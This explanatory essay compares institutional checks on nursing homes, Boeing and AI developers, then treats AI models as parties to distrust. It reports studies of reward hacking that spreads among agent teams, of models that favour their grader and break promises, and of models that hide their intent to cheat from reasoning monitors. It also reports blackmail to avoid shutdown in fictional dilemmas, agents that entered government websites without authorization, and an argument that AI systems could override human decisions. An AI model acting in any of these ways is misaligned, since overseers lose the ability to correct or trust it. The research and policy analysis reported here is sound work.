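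More detailed rules can make ritualism worse, but both the industry and advocacy groups ask for them. When a home fails a vague standard, its operators complain that a similar home passed, so the industry wants more precision. Advocacy groups want it because they think vague standards are hard to enforce. By 1986 American homes had to meet more than 500 federal standards, and most states had added at least as many of their own. Inspectors seldom got more time, so with each new rule they checked the others less carefully.

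The Australian inspectors agreed closely using only 31 broad standards, so consistent ratings do not seem to require hundreds of narrow ones. This counts against long checklists for AI audits, but less against the simple bans that Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC want, because a company cannot use good paperwork to hide a banned product that is on sale.

AI audits may be even more prone to ritualism than nursing home inspections. A nursing home inspector can look for pressure sores and ask residents how they are, but an AI auditor who wants to prevent a pandemic cannot measure success by counting pandemics, and so is tempted to rely on documents instead. Suppose the developer in the running example promises in its safety framework to hold a risk review before every release. An auditor can confirm that the meeting took place and everyone signed the minutes without learning whether anyone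 there would have stopped the release. The auditor could learn more by asking for a case in which a review changed a decision, and by repeating some of the tests.

The problem persisted in nursing homes. Sturmberg and Gainsford (2019), in *Harmful consequences of bureaucratic rigour*, criticize Australian aged care for focusing overwhelmingly on documents at the expense of residents' wellbeing. The Conversation's *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* reports that inspectors eventually found that 45 of Bupa's 72 Australian homes failed health and safety standards, although the regulator had inspected and certified Bupa's homes. Certification had clearly been a poor guide to the care that residents received.

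### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation gives regulated companies a larger role in their own oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, so they check their own employer's designs. A House Transportation Committee inquiry (2020) described this as an inherent conflict of interest.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing, including about the effects of repeated MCAS activation. According to Business Jet Traveler, the concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate design changes. The committee also found that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots,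 and that production pressure had jeopardized safety.

The FAA's own experts were not a reliable second check. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the House committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". More expertise would not have been enough, because people at both organizations already knew enough to object, but those with the power to act either did not hear the objections or overrode them.

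The evidence is limited because the House Transportation Committee's majority staff wrote the final report, and investigators looked into this aircraft because it had crashed. A single disaster cannot show how often delegated certification fails, or whether a regulator that did all the certification itself would have done better.

Of these cases, Boeing's is closest to AI in how much the regulator depends on the company. An AI developer's engineers also know its model best, and the developer controls access to it. But aviation had settled engineering standards and long experience of investigating crashes. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff would have less to check their judgments against.

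The case also shows a weakness in internal warning channels. Illinois provides for anonymous warnings to the AI developer's own officers and directors. The Boeing representative had also raised concerns inside the company, without success. A developer's employee who runs tests for the government should therefore have to report any serious concern directly to the regulator. If the regulator's managers overrule their experts, they should have to give written reasons that an outside body can review.

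## How AI developers have behaved under their own and outside checks

Boeing was an ordinary company with shareholders to satisfy. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tried to design a company whose investors could not overrule its public mission. That should have made it the AI developer that could best be trusted to check itself.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both and could appoint or dismiss the chief executive. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AI systems generally smarter than people would benefit all of humanity. The independent directors held no shares in the subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Most of this arrangement was consistent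 with Madison's thinking, since the overseers' income did not depend on the company's profits.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the board. All three had voted to dismiss Altman, though Sutskever had since publicly regretted his vote.

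The directors had the legal right to refuse. But OpenAI's value lay in its engineers and in the computing power Microsoft supplied, and the directors could not stop either from going elsewhere. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they stood to lose a lot of money if it collapsed. They also had honest reasons to object, because nobody had told them what Altman had done wrong.

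Toner and McCauley (2024) conclude in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had joined the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's structure could be a model for others. They argue that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, and that governments must therefore start building effective regulation.

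Their successors on the board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in The Economist a few days later. They relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The review also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board had commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot fully check the findings.

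If WilmerHale was right, the case is weaker evidence that profit defeated safety than Toner and McCauley suggest. The two also lost the dispute, which gives them a reason to blame the structure rather than their own handling of it. The directors might have kept more support if they had published their evidence, or had ordered an outside inquiry before dismissing anyone. Still, the case shows that a board with the power to dismiss a chief executive can be unable to use it when staff and investors together oppose the decision, and the same could happen in a dispute over a failed capability test.

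### OpenAI's new structure and Anthropic's trust

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. After the restructuring that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company's shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. The two boards initially had mostly the same members, which made the foundation a weaker check on the company than its formal powers suggest.

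Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival developer, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Musk would gain from a weaker OpenAI, but that doesn't make his accusation false, and Madison's design relies on rivals having such motives. The nonprofit kept its control after officials outside the company became involved. This outcome fits Toner and McCauley's conclusion better than the events of 2023 do.

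Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees do not manage the company, so they would have to act through the directors they elect. This is slower than dismissing a chief executive directly, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, and may be more durable for that reason.

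A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, a weakness that OpenAI's board did not have in its founding documents. Anthropic included this provision as a safeguard in case the untested arrangement went wrong, but it also lets sufficiently united investors remove the check on them. This will matter more if Anthropic sells shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it has filed the papers to do so. The trust has not yet faced a dispute like OpenAI's, so neither its supporters nor its critics can know how it would fare in one.

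### Scoring companies' promises

Looking at which promises companies keep when nobody enforces them tests the presumption of self-interest more broadly than one company's crisis can. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

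The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%. The table gives some results for individual indicators.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
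| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

A self-interested company would produce roughly this pattern. Every company reported what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues point out the market rewards. Far fewer showed that they had done things customers would not notice. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. The average score for protecting weights was 17% according to the abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores imply the lower figure.

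Secrecy is a reasonable excuse for some of this, because a company that describes its defences in detail helps thieves. But it doesn't explain why eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, since such a scheme is useless unless people know about it.

The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing gets zero, and one that publishes a good policy and ignores it gets full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies that make no audio or images got credit for the commitment to label such content without doing anything.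 The scores also can't show whether a company would have behaved the same way without signing the commitments.

Two other scorecards have similar limits. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average score fell to 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, from 58 a year earlier. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the drop. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The largest American developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggested that such companies want to avoid embarrassingly low scores but have no incentive to lead.

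The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. Unlike yes-or-no indicators, expert grades can reflect the quality of a policy, but another panel might grade differently.

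In all three exercises, the companies supply most of the evidence. A regulator could use the scores to decide which questions to ask, but the scores would not have revealed a false pass on a capability test. The 2023 commitments included no way to monitor compliance, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, tailored to the companies that sign them, and publicly verifiable.

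### A promise withdrawn

Companies can also change a promise before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Anthropic instead promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

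Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world might be less safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended the change as necessary for flexibility, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

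The argument may well be correct, since a pause by one company does little good if its customers move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. But any developer could use the same argument at any time to justify carrying on. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it gave up the promise because it was unwise or because keeping it was about to become burdensome. A law that bound all developers would make Anthropic's reasons matter much less, because a company would no longer have to choose between stopping alone and not stopping.

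OpenAI's framework had a similar history in 2026, except that OpenAI acted on its promise first. In August it paused some work under the rules it had written, and at the same time announced that it was rewriting them. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company explained that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical. Safety frameworks need updating as models improve, but a rule offers outsiders little protection if a developer can rewrite it as soon as it starts to restrict the developer's work.

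### Costs that companies accepted

The August pause nevertheless suggests that developers do not always put profit first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's new safeguards. OpenAI's testing of its own models had led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. The framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some work for two weeks, its first pause over safety.

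OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the company needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On a training run that used $1 billion of computing, the extra 20% would cost about $200 million, or 200 times the largest fine for a single violation under California's law.

In September OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. It then delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company's researchers were worried about unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).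 The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

All of this happened under some pressure. California's law fines large developers that break their own frameworks, although the fine is so small that it is unlikely to have been decisive. The attack on Hugging Face had already embarrassed OpenAI. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra became public the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking careful. A model that breaks into other people's computers is also a commercial and legal problem for its maker, so a purely selfish company might have paused too.

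When a critic, Nathan Calvin, asked what kind of company Anthropic was, Amodei cited its support for California's law, strict filters on biological questions, a delayed model, the clash with the Pentagon, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei conceded that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, but he doesn't think the actions were schemes.

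Hume called his own maxim false in fact, and that seems right for AI developers too. They sometimes give up money and time for safety. But most of the sacrifices outsiders know about were either responses to dangers that were already visible or ones the company had a reason to publicize, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do about a failed test that nobody else knew of. Amodei doesn't ask people to trust developers that far, and wrote to Calvin that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

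OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes what the company changed after its pauses. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

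These are sensible controls, and some would work even if a careless engineer ran the experiment. But OpenAI's own people review the documentation and give the order to halt. A switch that works in 35 seconds is little use if the person responsible for it would lose a bonus by pressing it. The controls guard well against mistakes by a model or a junior employee, but much less well against the executives who decide when to release.

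### What an outside review found

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its case for safety more often than it had to. Its main examiner has been METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the company's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It has several steps:

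1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that tests have missed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. If a model did misbehave in some situations, monitoring and containment would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The last step is weakest against a model whose misalignment is pervasive and unknown, which is the case where it would be needed most. Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to stop such a model, so a great deal depends on step 3.

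In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reassurance will be short-lived, because developers are working hard to make their models more capable.

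They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. An assessment that could miss a high risk gives little reassurance, even when its result is correct. Suppose the chance of high risk is 10%, and a company's assessment would come out as "low" 90% of the time if the risk is low and 60% of the time if it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance of high risk only to about 7%.

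Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that the company withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold each example, but a careful member of the public who read all 186 pages would have come away with too favourable an impression of its monitoring.

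METR had criticized Anthropic's reasoning before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic revised both documents during the reviews, so outside criticism had some effect.

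In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in one of its safety filters that it had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. The disclosure counts against treating Anthropic as a knave, but the gap was a failure of competence, which is as much a reason for outside checks as dishonesty would be.

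Expecting an outside review may itself help a developer find its mistakes. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. A contractor's test environment, which should have been sealed, was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, its staff realized that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

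When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, Axios reports. But by late September, both companies had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026).

### Reviews that depend on consent

METR did its October review on Anthropic's terms. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, saw only the internal report and could not inspect the systems it described. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or forbidden its publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. Still, readers cannot tell whether reviewers soften their language when a company can block publication, and the public might never hear of a review that was blocked.

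METR had taken on this review before Anthropic improved the terms. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15, five days before the review appeared, that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and it gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis. In September, Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators like these, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

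The new access led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), among other early results. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This kind of judgment most needs an outside reviewer, because Anthropic had an interest in finding that its models had not crossed the threshold.

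The public, however, cannot check METR's reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, especially for people who want AI development to slow down, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered.

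Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks outsiders should see as much of the evidence as possible. In her view, companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should first produce better evidence. Publishing it would let rival developers copy methods that work and bring in scientists who do not profit from speed. It would also let people judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

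Gyges (2026), writing before the new access began, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

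Gyges goes too far in denying that METR is any check, since a captive reviewer would probably not have called Anthropic's report far from adequate. The objection that METR lacks authority is much harder to answer, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome finding. As in Gujarat, an examiner's independence is precarious if the company being examined decides whether to allow another examination.

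Outside assessors also examine only the developers that consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. A developer with more to hide could have declined, so the companies that volunteer are a poor guide to the industry. A volunteer that receives harsh reviews while its rivals receive none may also reasonably question whether to keep taking part.

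Suppose METR's embedded staff found that the developer in the running example had reported a false pass. Under the new terms they could publish that conclusion, a great improvement on a review the developer could veto. But they could not order another test or stop the release, and the developer might redact the logs that proved them right. A legal right of access would protect the examiners from dismissal. A legislature could also let a public official read the redacted evidence and state whether it supports the examiners' conclusion, without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

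## AI systems as the party to be distrusted

Examiners with a legal right of access could confirm that a developer ran its capability test honestly and reported the true score. But the model could still be dangerous if it behaves differently in use than it did in the test, so institutionalized distrust has to cover the model as well as the developer.

It is unclear whether an AI model has private interests, as Hume's knave does, but the presumption of knavery doesn't depend on them. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well, and this can produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a system for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. The system had no selfish motive, but it could have badly misled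 doctors who relied on it. Checks are justified if a model may have learned to serve something other than its users and good test results do not rule this out.

### Siding with the grader

A model may learn to satisfy the criteria of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, gave models false beliefs.

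Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then did what it had learned the grader rewarded, its beliefs about the grader were driving its behaviour.

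The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
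|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference also widened in a task where the model had an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. On trivial matters of coding style, the grader's influence on the model relative to that of users and leadership also grew over training, though the increase was weak or uncertain in some kinds of task.

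This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and implanting the beliefs may have changed the models in other ways. These versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives the models it releases. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who tests models, because an examiner who tested the late version while it believed honesty would be rewarded would have found it fairly trustworthy. A developer that behaves well only while it expects a second test poses the same problem.

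### Which devices transfer

Most methods that limit what officials can do or reveal what they have done also work on AI models, but most methods that give officials a reason to behave well do not.

| Device | How it works on officials | How well it transfers to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and audit | Records expose misconduct | Well, since a computer can record every action |
| Stop orders | A superior suspends the official | Well, if the model cannot disable the switch |
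| Separated duties | Nobody approves their own work | Well, if something other than the model controls its permissions |
| Appeal | Someone else can correct a decision | Well, if a competent person hears the appeal |
| Collective decision | Several people seldom share one fault | Only if the models fail independently |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report wrongdoing and keep their jobs | Partly: a model has no job to lose, but somebody must act on its report |
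| Punishment | Officials fear losing money, office or liberty | Poorly |
| Reputation | Past conduct affects a career | Poorly, since the developer bears most of the consequences |
| Fixed terms and rotation | A different person takes over | Poorly, since a new copy has the same faults |

Logging may work better on models than on people. Recording an employee's every keystroke could reduce their goodwill, but models are not known to resent being monitored. The log should cover the model's actions as well as its reasoning. In tests designed to reveal whether models try to please their graders, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of those cases.

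Stopping a model can also be easier than dismissing a person. When OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, loyal staff threatened to leave with him. A model has no such staff, although a company that depends on it for daily business will hesitate to switch it off.

Retraining is the closest thing to punishing a model, but it works by changing the model rather than deterring it, and the change is not always the intended one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalized a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention to cheat.

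Something like deterrence might still work on a model that tries to do what it expects its grader to reward. Random inspections could restrain it if it could not predict which tasks inspectors would check. But they would stop working once it concluded that nobody was checking, or that inspectors could no longer act on what they found.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments on teams of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). The experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking the rules.

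When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that could read each other's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. When the instructions mentioned that passing code would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy.

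Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated themselves. The rejected code had stayed in the record, where other agents could see how to pass. In another experiment, the record noted that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

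Warnings worked better if they came before the cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned its teammates in the team chat about the faulty test, 20% of them cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record had marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings arrive before the work is accepted.

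The experiments also suggest a modest use for fixed terms. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting an agent can thus remove habits picked up from its teammates, but not faults that come from its training.

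Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The spread of cheating varied widely between problems. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but on another problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

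### Using one AI to watch another

People cannot read everything that thousands of agents write, so companies have good reason to let AI systems check each other. Madison's rival branches of government are a precedent, but they check each other only if they are independent. Two copies of the same model have the same training and may make the same mistakes.

If a monitor misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions, two such monitors whose misses are unrelated would together miss only 1%, while two copies that always make the same mistakes would still miss 10%. Monitors from different developers probably fall somewhere in between. If half of each monitor's misses are actions that would fool any monitor, and the rest are unrelated, two monitors together miss about 5.3%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 5%.

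Giving a copy of a model a different job can help keep it from failing in the same way as the other copies. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed, yet it rejected nearly all their cheats. The greater danger in these experiments was that agents influenced each other. If three agents each have a 4% chance of cheating and decide independently, all three will cheat in about one in 16,000 teams. If seeing an accepted cheat raises each agent's chance to 94%, all three will cheat in 83% of teams. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they can see anyone else's.

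Using a different developer's model may help too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A regulator therefore could not simply pick the most honest model to oversee the others.

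Højmark and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution. If training with graders makes models more inclined to please graders, monitors from different developers that train this way may share that weakness. A hidden test or a fixed limit on an agent's spending does not have it, so either may add more protection than another AI monitor would.

### Models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposes treating AI models the way companies treat employees with access to sensitive systems, who can make mistakes or be compromised without being malicious. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company could buy a model from any developer but would decide for itself what the model may read and do.

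Most of Nadella's principles resemble those used to control officials. No model should verify its own work or be the only one on which an important outcome depends. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. When a system fails, companies should promptly tell those affected. Nadella supports using models to test each other, but warns that one opaque model monitoring another inside opaque software creates "nested black boxes". The controls on a model's access should therefore be outside the model.

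Nadella repeated the comparison at a bank's event in Sydney in November. Neely (2026) discusses it in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* and notes that a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. Like the two-signature rule, this restriction implies nothing about the analyst's character. But a bank also relies on the analyst's fear of dismissal and prosecution. A model has no comparable fear, so it should have narrower permissions than an employee with an equally good record.

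Microsoft has also drafted rules for its own models. In September 2026 it published a 37-page Humanist AI Code of Conduct, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

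That last rule applies exactly to Vaid's agents. Many of them broke a similar rule in their instructions, so Microsoft will have to train its models to follow the code, not just show it to them. Even then, the code cannot be the only safeguard. Nadella's emergency brake also has to work on a model that has not learned to accept shutdown, since that may be the model somebody most needs to shut down.

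### The case for good character

Madison had to accept politicians as they were, but an AI developer can try to change its model's dispositions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports some success. The research mainly used older Claude models, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

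Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, brought it close to zero. Training on the advice examples also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on the dilemmas themselves did not reduce misbehaviour there.

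In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

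Good character could restrain a model when nobody is watching, or when no rule exists because nobody foresaw the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 was honest in Vaid's experiments, which is consistent with this hope, and Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain its honesty. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also cannot rule out that Claude would act harmfully in some situations, and they recommend aggressive monitoring during training.

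The evidence of good character also comes largely from tests, and a model that sides with its grader might pass them. METR's reviewers likewise gave limited weight to alignment training when they judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low. In the running example, a second test was worth running until the chance of honesty passed 98.3%. If similar figures applied to a model, current tests of character could not justify dropping the other checks. A developer has reason to use both character training and checks, because the training makes misconduct less likely and the checks limit the damage if the training has failed.

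### When the model should distrust people

Checks that always side with people over models will fail when the model is right. Maggetti (2026) argues in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI systems should be able to distrust people too. A system can distrust someone in Maggetti's sense without being conscious, for example by giving less weight to their unreliable instructions or looking for confirmation elsewhere.

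Maggetti would let AI systems question, and perhaps even override, human decisions in some high-stakes settings, but acknowledges that this could make the systems harder to control. The goal is "watchful trust", in which humans and AI systems trust each other but also oversee each other vigilantly.

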